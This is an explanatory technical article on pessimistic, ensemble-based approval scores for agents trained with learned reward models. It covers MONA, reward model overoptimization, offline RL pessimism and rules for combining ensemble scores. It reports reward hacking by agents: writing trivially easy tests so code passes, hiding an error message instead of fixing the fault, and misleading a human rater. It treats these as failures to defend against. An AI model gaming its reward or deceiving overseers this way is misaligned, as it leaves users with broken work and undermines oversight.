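# Pessimistic approval scores from ensembles of learned reward models

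## What is an approval score, and why can an agent exploit a learned one?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought high rewards. A system that takes many actions in a row, such as one that writes a program, runs it and repairs what fails, is usually called an agent. For most of the work that people want from agents, nobody can write the reward as a formula, so somebody or something has to judge the work. Judges make mistakes, and the system tends to find them during training. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting errors in the reward rather than by doing the task well.

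An approver scores the actions that an agent proposes. It can be a person, a language model instructed to give a rating, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained on human or AI preferences to predict how good an output or action is. The score it gives is the approval score, which includes a judgement of how the action will turn out later. Training takes far more scores than people can cheaply supply, so the approver is often a learned model. Pessimistic approval is a safeguard for learned approvers. Several reward models score the same action, and the agent receives a lower score when their estimates are uncertain.

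### Training one action at a time

Approval scores matter most in a method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed in January 2025. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method is easiest to understand against what it replaces. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks each action to maximize the reward now plus the rewards that should follow:

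$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make distant rewards count for less. The sum on the right makes the agent plan ahead, which also makes it worthwhile to prepare a reward hack several steps in advance. In one experiment, a language-model agent wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, because the hack needs at least two steps and neither would work alone.

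MONA throws the sum away and puts an overseer's opinion in its place. Each action is there to maximize only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still behave with foresight, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. One restriction is essential: the approval must not depend on what the action actually led to, since that would let the later rewards back in. In practice a single number can cover both terms.

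Theorem 3.1 of the same paper shows that the change removes the agent's incentive to control later situations and rewards, and with it the incentive to set up a hack now and benefit from it later. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. The proof uses a diagram of causes and effects in the training set-up, where a control incentive requires a chain of arrows that starts at the action, passes through the quantity, and ends at something that counts towards the agent's objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later situation to every later reward. In MONA, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count when the agent chooses $a_i$, so no chain passes through anything later.

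Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control the present situation, reward and approval score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of an agent that makes a human rater think an action will lead to desirable outcomes. They add that letting the agent explain why its action is a good idea can make such single-step hacking more likely. The theorem also concerns incentives and does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent could still stumble on the first half of a multi-step hack because that half happened to score well by itself.

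So MONA replaces a hard problem with a narrower one, which is scoring a single action correctly. The paper proves that MONA finds an optimal policy (a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions) if the approval equals each action's true long-run value under the best possible policy. Real approval will fall short of that. The paper's experiments with noisy approval suggest that it need not be perfect, but an action that the approver overrates by accident is rewarded as much as one that deserves the same score.

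### How a reward model learns to score

Asking people to put a number on an action gives inconsistent answers, so reward models usually learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two candidates and says which is better. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in their survey of the statistics involved. It assumes that each candidate has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

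$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities, and the absolute level of a score has no meaning. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Developers typically build the network by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number.

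In nearly all published work, the candidates are responses to a prompt. For an agent they would be actions in a situation, and the arithmetic is the same. Liu and colleagues describe the prompt as the situation and the whole response as one action, with nothing following it. Response experiments are therefore a fair model of a single MONA step in that both optimize one choice against one score. The model is poorer when it comes to judging that choice, because the approver of an agent's action has to guess at its future consequences, while the judge of a chat response can mostly see the finished product.

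A reward model also scores any action it is given, even one that resembles nothing in its training comparisons, with no sign that the score is a guess.

### Choosing the top score selects for error

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which means drawing n candidates, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose an agent draws 100 equally good actions, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The action with the largest positive error wins, and that error alone makes its score too high.

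How much too high is a standard calculation. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula, which for the largest of n draws comes to

$$n\int x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\phi(x)\,dx$$

with $\phi$ the bell curve and $\Phi$ the share of it lying below $x$. The integral has to be worked out numerically. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* lists the average gap between the highest and lowest draw as 5.015 for 100 draws and 3.078 for 10, and because the bell curve is symmetric the highest draw sits half that distance above the middle. The approver therefore overrates the winner of 100 by about 2.5 on average, and the winner of 10 by about 1.5. Searching harder makes the overrating worse, though slowly.

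Decision analysts knew of this effect well before anyone trained a reward model. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when an organization estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, that project will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. With three projects worth nothing and errors of the same size as above, the average disappointment is 0.85. In their *Correction to* the article, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated some of the figures and confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, because a clearly better option is chosen mostly for its true value rather than for an error in its favor.

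Reinforcement learning does the same thing more slowly. Each update makes high-scoring actions more probable, whether their scores are high because of merit or error. Random errors in an approver's scores for the same action would average out over many updates, but a reward model's errors do not, because a trained network is a fixed function and overrates the same action by the same amount each time.

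Overrating is not yet harm, however. In the example all 100 actions were equally good, so the agent lost nothing by taking the lucky one. To see when selection makes things worse, take scores that equal true quality plus independent noise, with both following a bell curve around zero. The average true quality of an action with a given score is then

$$\text{score}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

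In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this formula to point out that if quality and noise vary equally, half of any high score reflects true quality. The action is worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means a better action on average. This kind of noise can therefore waste effort but cannot lower the true quality.

### When the true quality falls

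In Gao and colleagues' experiments with single responses from language models, true quality did fall. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute, now known as a gold reward model. They used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned score still rises while true quality falls.

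To measure how far the optimization had gone they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much the probabilities of a trained policy differ from those of the policy it started as. For best-of-n it is simply $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so 100 candidates amount to about 3.6 units and 60,000 to about 10. Writing $d$ for the square root of this distance, they found that the gold score under best-of-n followed

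$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and declines from there. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a slightly different shape, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also raised the gold scores, except that below roughly 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.

Independent noise cannot produce the fall under the assumptions above, so the fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses that lie outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher without limit, and optimization will then push towards lengths at which longer answers are no longer better. These errors are not independent, and they are largest on the unfamiliar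 outputs that optimization moves towards. A good result on held-out comparisons therefore offers limited reassurance because, as Liu and colleagues stress, a model can be accurate on average over the kind of data it learned from and badly wrong on the particular output that an optimizer selects.

The usual countermeasure is a KL penalty. Training maximizes the score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting policy, so moving away from familiar behaviour helps only if it raises the score by more than the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy from going too far, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Farquhar and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that distance from the starting policy has no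 direct connection with how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. The penalty applies to a novel action at the same rate whether the reward model scores that action accurately or gets it completely wrong.

More training data helps, but the gain grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, again on single responses, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score that best-of-n could reach with each amount. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. If the square-root law holds, this 500-fold increase in data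 raises the attainable gain by about 40%. Their theory models the task as using noisy comparisons to choose among draws from a bell curve, which is the 100-action example again, except that the actions differ in true quality.

### Ignorance and noise

If labels alone push the peak back so slowly, it would help to know which scores to trust. An approver's score can be uncertain for two reasons, which need different treatment.

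Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels, and more data would not remove it. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and even a careful annotator will be inconsistent when two responses are almost equally good. Aouad and colleagues included runs in which the gold model's labels followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always favouring the better response, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels then differed from the noiseless ones. Even a reward model that reproduced every gold score exactly would have failed to predict those differing labels.

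Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more of the right data would reduce it. In the simplest Bradley-Terry setting, the error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, but each comparison is informative only about the features that differ between its two candidates. If no comparison involved an agent deleting files, ten thousand more comparisons about the tone of its emails would leave the score for a deletion as uncertain as before. Deleting a file is then an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, action for that approver.

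Reward hacking depends on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the reward model has not learned. When annotators split evenly between two actions and the reward model has learned this, it scores the two alike, and the agent has no error to exploit. Lowering both scores would do some harm without preventing any exploitation. Disagreement among annotators can still add to epistemic uncertainty, because a model learns more slowly from noisy labels. Even so, caution should depend on the approver's epistemic uncertainty, which a single score cannot show. A middling score may mean that the model has learned that the action is mediocre, or that it has learned too little to score the action reliably.

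The proposal is to train several reward models for the same job, called an ensemble, that differ in some way, such as in the random numbers that set their initial weights. The models should agree where the comparison data clearly show which action is better, but elsewhere each extrapolates in its own way, so the spread of their scores is a rough measure of uncertainty. The agent receives a score that drops as the spread widens, for instance the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An action that one model overrates by chance no longer gets the highest score unless the others overrate it too.

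If the approvers' errors were independent, averaging four of them would halve the overrating in the 100-action example, from about 2.5 to about 1.25, even before any penalty for disagreement. But reward models that share training data and started from the same pretrained network may well make the same mistakes, and a mistake they all make produces no disagreement.

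## Why does offline reinforcement learning lower uncertain scores?

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset of past experience, such as medical records or logs of human driving, because learning by trial and error would be slow, costly or dangerous. The agent therefore cannot test actions that look good. Around 2020, researchers worked out why such an agent should lower its estimate of an action when the estimate is uncertain, and by how much. A reward model similarly learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and once training against it begins, usually nobody checks whether the actions it rates highest deserve their scores.

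### Why overrating goes uncorrected

An agent that learns by trial and error corrects some of its own mistakes. If it overestimates the reward from an action, it tries the action, gets less than it expected and lowers its estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes the errors that persist when an agent learns only from a fixed record of actions taken by an earlier policy. The agent learns a Q-function, which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. Training pushes the new policy towards actions with high Q-values, including actions outside the record whose values are high by mistake, and the agent gets no new experience that would lower those values.

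The mistakes also spread to earlier steps. The training target for an action is its immediate reward plus the estimated value of whatever the new policy would do next. If that next action is missing from the record and overrated, the target for the step before it is too high, and the error passes back from there.

A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't spread errors in this way, because each comparison has its own label, but choosing actions by its scores still favours the ones it overrates. Developers can restore some of the missing feedback by labelling the trained agent's outputs, but the reward model doesn't change between rounds of labelling.

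### Three cautious methods

Conservative Q-Learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds two terms to the usual training loss. One pushes down the values of actions that the new policy favours, and the other pushes up the values of actions in the record. The effect is easiest to see with a single decision and a separate value for each action. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives

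$$Q(a)=\hat r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average recorded reward, $\pi(a)$ is how often the new policy takes the action, $\pi_\beta(a)$ is how often the record contains it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the caution. With $\alpha=1$, an action that the policy takes half the time but that makes up only 5% of the record loses 9 points. An action that the policy takes 10% of the time and that makes up 40% of the record gains 0.75.

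Some individual values can therefore be too high, but Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the average value over the policy's own choices is probably no higher than the truth. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as the record grows. On simulated control tasks, where an agent takes many actions in a row, the method often achieved two to five times the return of earlier ones. However, it can push values lower than necessary. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) proposes a variant that learns from several recorded steps at a time to reduce this excess.

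Conservative Q-Learning never estimates uncertainty directly, since rarity in the record stands in for it. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an explicit estimate. Their agent first learns a simulator from the record, which predicts the next situation and the reward, and then trains inside the simulator on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the simulator's prediction may be. If $u$ is never smaller than the simulator's actual error, and $\lambda$ is large enough to convert that error into lost reward, then a policy's penalized return in the simulator never exceeds its true return. The agent then maximizes a lower bound on its true return, so it cannot gain by exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

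An agent trained with the penalty can still learn behavior that the recordings don't contain. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated cheetah had to learn to jump from recordings of running. MOPO's average return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the underlying algorithm without the penalty. The best recorded episode had earned 1,809. The penalized version also had the higher average on eleven of twelve standard datasets of simulated robots, though the scores often varied widely between runs. On the twelfth, it scored 24 and the unpenalized version scored 56. A related method, MOReL, has a harsher rule. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as ending an episode in the simulator early when the ensemble disagrees strongly.

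*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the most general analysis. Its method, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step of a task. At each step it estimates the value of every action, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$, limits the result to the possible range of values, and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty must be an uncertainty quantifier, meaning that with high probability the estimates for all situations, actions and steps are simultaneously within $\Gamma$ of the values they are meant to estimate.

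Online agents often add a measure of uncertainty to their estimates as a bonus for exploring, because they learn something from trying an uncertain action even if it turns out badly. An offline agent gets no new data from its choices, so Jin and colleagues subtract the measure instead.

### The case of a single decision

The reason for subtracting the uncertainty fits into a few lines when there is only one decision to make. Let $r(a)$ be the true value of action $a$, let $\hat r(a)$ be its estimate, and suppose that every estimate is within a known margin of the truth:

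$$|\hat r(a)-r(a)|\le b(a)\quad\text{for every action } a$$

The cautious rule picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest value of $\hat r(a)-b(a)$. Take any other action $a^*$ for comparison, such as the best one. Then

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a^*)-b(a^*)\;\ge\;r(a^*)-2b(a^*)$$

The first inequality holds because no estimate exceeds the truth by more than its margin. The second holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lowered score. The third holds because the estimate of $a^*$ is at most $b(a^*)$ too low. So the cautious rule loses at most $2b(a^*)$ compared with $a^*$.

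Now let the agent pick the action $\tilde a$ with the highest plain estimate. The same reasoning gives

$$r(\tilde a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\tilde a)-b(\tilde a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a^*)-b(\tilde a)\;\ge\;r(a^*)-b(a^*)-b(\tilde a)$$

The loss is now bounded by $b(a^*)+b(\tilde a)$, and it can come arbitrarily close to that bound when $a^*$ is underrated and $\tilde a$ overrated by their full margins. The bound now includes the chosen action's margin, which may be huge for an unfamiliar action. With the cautious rule, that margin cancels out because the rule subtracts each action's margin from its score before comparing actions.

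The cautious rule also prevents the disappointment that Smith and Winkler described, since the chosen candidate's lowered score is never above its true value. But the subtraction changes which candidate is chosen only if the margins differ, because subtracting the same margin from all 100 scores leaves their order unchanged.

### Which actions the data must cover

Coverage is how well the training data represent the actions whose value must be judged. The cautious rule needs the data to cover only one good action well, because the bound $2b(a^*)$ does not depend on bad actions.

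Jin and colleagues illustrate this with average rewards, where the average for an action tried $N$ times has a standard error of $1/\sqrt N$. Suppose a good action is worth 1 and was tried 100 times, so its standard error is 0.1. Another 100 actions are worth 0 and were tried once each, so their standard errors are 1. The highest of their estimates will be about 2.5, as in the earlier example of selection among equally good actions. The plain rule of picking the highest estimate will almost certainly choose a worthless action and lose 1.

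Suppose the cautious rule subtracts a margin of 3.5 standard errors from each estimate, which is wide enough for all 101 margins to hold at once with a probability of about 95%. The good action's score drops to about 0.65 and the best worthless action's to about −1, so the rule picks the good action. If the margins hold, the loss is at most 0.7. With 10,000 trials of the good action, that bound falls to 0.07, but the plain rule still loses 1 because more data on the good action doesn't reduce the errors in the other estimates.

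Making the plain rule safe would require enough data on every bad action that none could get the top score by luck. An agent that writes commands or text has far too many possible actions for that. Developers can, however, deliberately collect examples of good work.

Jin and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve much on this bound in general. In a setting where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they prove that every algorithm faces some problems on which its expected loss is as large as their bound, up to a factor that depends on the number of features and steps. If the best action is unfamiliar, $b(a^*)$ is large, and the guarantee is useful only for comparing the chosen action with the best familiar one.

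### Myopic training makes every step a single decision

For a task with many steps, Jin and colleagues bound the loss by twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The penalties add up because each estimate of an action's value includes estimates for all the steps after it. In their linear setting with good coverage, the bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

MONA (Farquhar et al.) optimizes each action for its own approval score and ignores everything that comes later. So each action matches the single decision in the proof, with the approval score as $\hat r(a)$. The true value $r(a)$ is how well the action serves the rest of the task, so the margin has to cover the approver's mistakes about consequences as well as about the action itself.

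Losses can still add up over a task. Suppose $r(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible. By a standard identity in reinforcement learning, the expected loss over the whole task then equals the expected sum of the losses at the steps the agent goes through, which is at most the expected sum of $2b(a^*)$ over those steps. The approver therefore needs to have learned about good actions in the situations this agent reaches, which may differ from those in its training data.

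Training also does not search through every action. If it produces an action whose lowered score is 0.1 below the highest lowered score, the guarantee weakens by 0.1.

### Preferences instead of rewards

The offline methods above learn from recorded rewards, but reward models usually learn from comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extended the argument to comparisons in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Their main case is a single decision, where the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. They assume that the true score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(a)=\theta\cdot\phi(a)$, and that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

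Fitting the weights to $n$ comparisons in the usual way leaves an error of at most about $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$ with probability $1-\delta$, but only when one measures it along the directions in which the compared responses differed. Write $\varepsilon_n$ for that bound, and $\Sigma$ for the matrix that records how much the compared pairs varied in each direction. For a response whose features differ by $x$ from those of some fixed reference response, the error in the difference between their scores is then at most

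$$b=\varepsilon_n\sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x}$$

The reference is needed because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of a score. The one-step proof still holds, since subtracting the same constant from every true value leaves all the losses unchanged. The margin is small when the annotators saw many pairs that differed in the same way as $x$, large when they saw few, and unlimited when they saw none.

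Zhu and colleagues prove that, with such a penalty, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ when the data cover good responses, where $n$ is the sample size. They also prove that, for every sample size above one, the plain estimate has an expected loss of at least 0.1 on some problems that meet the same coverage condition.

The formula for $b$ assumes fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights and the formula no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues suggest the regularization already used in policy training as one practical form of pessimism. This is usually a KL penalty, which does not depend on which comparisons the annotators made.

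### Best-of-n

Best-of-n picks the response with the highest estimated reward. The fix that follows most directly from the proof is to pick the response with the highest lower bound on reward instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) does this with a lower confidence bound computed from preference data, and its guarantee again depends only on how well the data cover good responses.

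Developers seldom have a margin for each response, though. What they can estimate is a reward model's average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from that. They assume that the model's mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ over the responses that a language model normally gives, and ask how well any selection method can do. Their answer depends on a coverage coefficient

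$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is the language model and $\pi$ is a better policy that one would like to match. If good responses make up 1% of what the model writes, and $\pi$ draws only from those, the coefficient is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there are cases with a loss of at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, provided that $C$ is at least 16. With an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a coefficient of 100, that comes to a quarter of the scale.

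Best-of-n can do much worse when $n$ is large. A reward model with an error of 0.1 could score 99% of responses exactly right and give full marks to the other 1%, which are worthless. The chance of drawing at least one of these is about 10% with 10 draws, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. If none of the correctly scored responses gets full marks, best-of-n returns a worthless response whenever it draws one.

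The one-step proof also suggests a way to limit this loss. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the responses of any policy $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, so this bound can serve as the margin $b$ for the whole policy. The policy with the highest average score minus this margin is then worse than the better policy by at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, which is eight times the lower bound.

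Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the coefficient itself, which with a well-chosen multiplier gives a guarantee of the same order. Maximizing the average score minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}C^\pi$ leads to the policy

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm approximates such a policy by drawing candidates and accepting them at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to pass. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.2$, no response can become more than six times as probable as before, so the worthless 1% in the example would grow to at most 6% however many candidates the algorithm draws. On a set of school mathematics problems, where each candidate is a complete response to one problem, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as the number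 of candidates grew, while that of the new algorithm did not fall. The average deduction in Conservative Q-Learning is $\alpha(C^\pi-1)$, with the record in place of the language model, so the two methods penalize the same quantity.

Such a penalty treats a new response the same way whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, find the penalty too conservative in practice for this reason, and subtract a separate uncertainty estimate from each response's score. They prove that their method outperforms best-of-n in a simplified linear setting, under assumptions they acknowledge are somewhat strong. Adjusting each response's score separately is more precise, but it again requires the right margin for each one.

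### The bound has to be valid

Every guarantee for a score of the form $\hat r(a)-b(a)$ requires $b(a)$ to bound the error for every action the agent might pick. If each margin holds with 95% probability, the error will exceed the margin for about five candidates in 100. Some of those five will be overrated, and the agent is most likely to pick one of them.

Suppose the margin is valid for $a^*$, but the approver overrates the chosen action by $e$ more than its margin. The same chain of inequalities then gives a loss of up to $2b(a^*)+e$. The agent will also tend to find actions with a large $e$, because training against the lowered score rewards any overrating that the margin doesn't cover. Very wide margins would be valid, but they would make $2b(a^*)$ too large for the bound to be useful.

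Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty is valid for linear models and for a family of smooth functions that extends them. Nobody has a comparable proof for the large neural networks that serve as reward models. Yu, Thomas and colleagues assume a valid error estimate in their theory. In practice, they use the largest standard deviation that any network in their ensemble predicts for its own output, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also doesn't measure disagreement between the networks, because they could all predict the same large standard deviation.

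An ensemble would give a valid bound if its members' errors were independent. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) treats the members of an ensemble as independent estimates of the true reward and uses the lowest. If five independent members each have an even chance of scoring an action too high, the probability that all five do is $1/32$, or about 3%. Among 100 candidate actions, about three would still have a lowest score above their true value. Reducing the chance of even one such action to about 5% would take eleven members.

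In practice, the ensemble members share training data, so their errors are not independent. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) states that penalizing the variance of an ensemble's scores is useful only if that variance tracks the true epistemic uncertainty. Experiments must determine how closely it does so. A larger multiplier can correct a spread that is too small everywhere by the same factor, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the members share.

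## How are several reward models' scores combined into one pessimistic score?

An ensemble gives each action several scores, $r_1,\dots,r_k$, one from each approver. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both need a single number, so the developer must choose a rule for combining the scores. Researchers developed the rules below for single responses from language models, but the same rules apply to an agent's actions. In MONA, the combined score would replace the overseer's approval.

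### The rules in use

The simplest rule is the mean, $\mu=\frac1k\sum_i r_i$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, point out that it isn't cautious, because one approver's mistake can still pull the result up. If four approvers correctly score an action at 1 and the fifth gives it 11, the mean is 3, while the median, or middle score, is 1. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tried the median as a robust estimate of the true reward. However, a single extreme score in either direction has little effect on the median, even when it is a low score that rightly warns against the action.

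The worst-case score is the minimum of the reward models' scores, $\min_i r_i$. If at least one model does not overrate an action, the minimum does not overrate it either. This method has no parameters to tune, which Coste and colleagues consider a major advantage. Its drawback is that a good action can be rejected because a single model underrates it.

Two other rules start from the mean and subtract a disagreement penalty. Both use the variance of the scores,

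$$\sigma^2=\frac1k\sum_i (r_i-\mu)^2$$

or its square root, the standard deviation $\sigma$. One rule is $\mu-c\,\sigma$, and Eisenstein and colleagues used it with $c=1$. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, treat this number as a lower confidence bound. If the true value followed a bell curve with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, it would lie above $\mu-\sigma$ with a probability of 84%, and above $\mu-1.645\,\sigma$ with a probability of 95%.

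The other rule is $\mu-\lambda\sigma^2$, which Coste and colleagues call uncertainty-weighted optimization. They report best-of-n results with $\lambda=0.5$ and some reinforcement learning results with $\lambda=0.1$.

### Five approvers and three actions

Suppose an agent is repairing a program and can choose between two actions. Action A is a small edit of a kind common in the approvers' training data, and its true value is 1. Action B, which is unfamiliar to all five approvers, deletes a folder that looks unused. The deletion would break the program, so B's true value is −0.8. The approvers score A at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. They score B at 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.3 and −0.8, so only the fifth score for B is correct.

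Action C hides the error message and leaves the fault in place. Its true value is 0, but all five approvers give it high scores of 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.5.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.50 | B |
| Median | 1.00 | 2.40 | 2.50 | B |
| Minimum | 0.90 | −0.80 | 2.40 | A |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.50 | 2.44 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.998 | 0.95 | 2.498 | A |
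| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.50 | B |

B wins under the mean because four large errors outweigh one correct warning. B does even better under the median, where the warning hardly counts. B loses by a wide margin under the minimum. It also loses under the variance penalty at $\lambda=0.5$, but only narrowly, and would win with any $\lambda$ below about 0.47. If the penalty uses the standard deviation instead, B wins with any multiplier below about 0.64.

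The formula used for the variance can also change whether A or B scores higher. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squares by $k$, while *RewardUQ* divides by $k-1$, the usual correction when estimating a variance from a sample. With five approvers, dividing by $k-1$ makes the variance a quarter larger. At $\lambda=0.4$, this lowers B's score from 1.12, which is ahead of A, to 0.95, which is behind. Copying a value of $\lambda$ from one implementation to another may therefore change the choices.

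Every rule chooses C when it is available, and no setting of $c$ or $\lambda$ would change that, because the approvers' scores for C are no more spread out than their scores for A. Adding the same amount to all five scores leaves their spread unchanged and raises the result of each rule by exactly that amount, so an error that all the approvers share stays in the combined score in full. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real example in which every reward model in the ensemble gave a good score to a language model's wordy reply that didn't answer the user.

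### One formula behind several rules

The penalties so far look like a list of reasonable guesses. Hahami and colleagues derive most of them from one principle. Imagine an adversary who wants the action to look bad and may change how much each approver's score counts. Equal weights are free, and moving away from them costs $\beta$ times the KL divergence from equal weights. The action's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

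$$\tilde r=\min_q\Big[\sum_i q_i r_i+\beta\sum_i q_i\log(k\,q_i)\Big]$$

The weights $q_i$ must be non-negative and add up to one. Setting the derivative for each weight equal to a common constant $\nu$, which enforces the sum, gives

$$r_i+\beta\big(\log(k\,q_i)+1\big)=\nu \quad\Rightarrow\quad q_i=\frac{e^{-r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\beta}}$$

so low scores get more weight. Putting these weights back into the total cancels the terms $\sum_i q_i r_i$ and leaves

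$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

This is the ensemble version of $-\beta\log\mathbb E[e^{-r/\beta}]$, known in finance as the entropic risk measure. With $\beta=1$, the adversary puts 86.5% of the weight on the fifth approver's score for B, and B's total is 0.66, while A's stays at 0.998.

A large $\beta$ makes any change of weights expensive, and the entropic score approaches the mean. A small $\beta$ makes it cheap, and the score approaches the minimum. More exactly, the score always lies between the minimum and the minimum plus $\beta\log k$. Between these limits it can be expanded as

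$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\dots$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. If the scores follow a bell curve, the later terms are zero and the two formulas agree exactly.

The scores for B are far from a bell curve, since four are close together and one is much lower. At $\beta=1$ the variance penalty gives B a score of 0.95, while the exact score is 0.66, because variance measures how widely the scores spread but not in which direction. Stopping at the variance term therefore makes the rule too lenient here.

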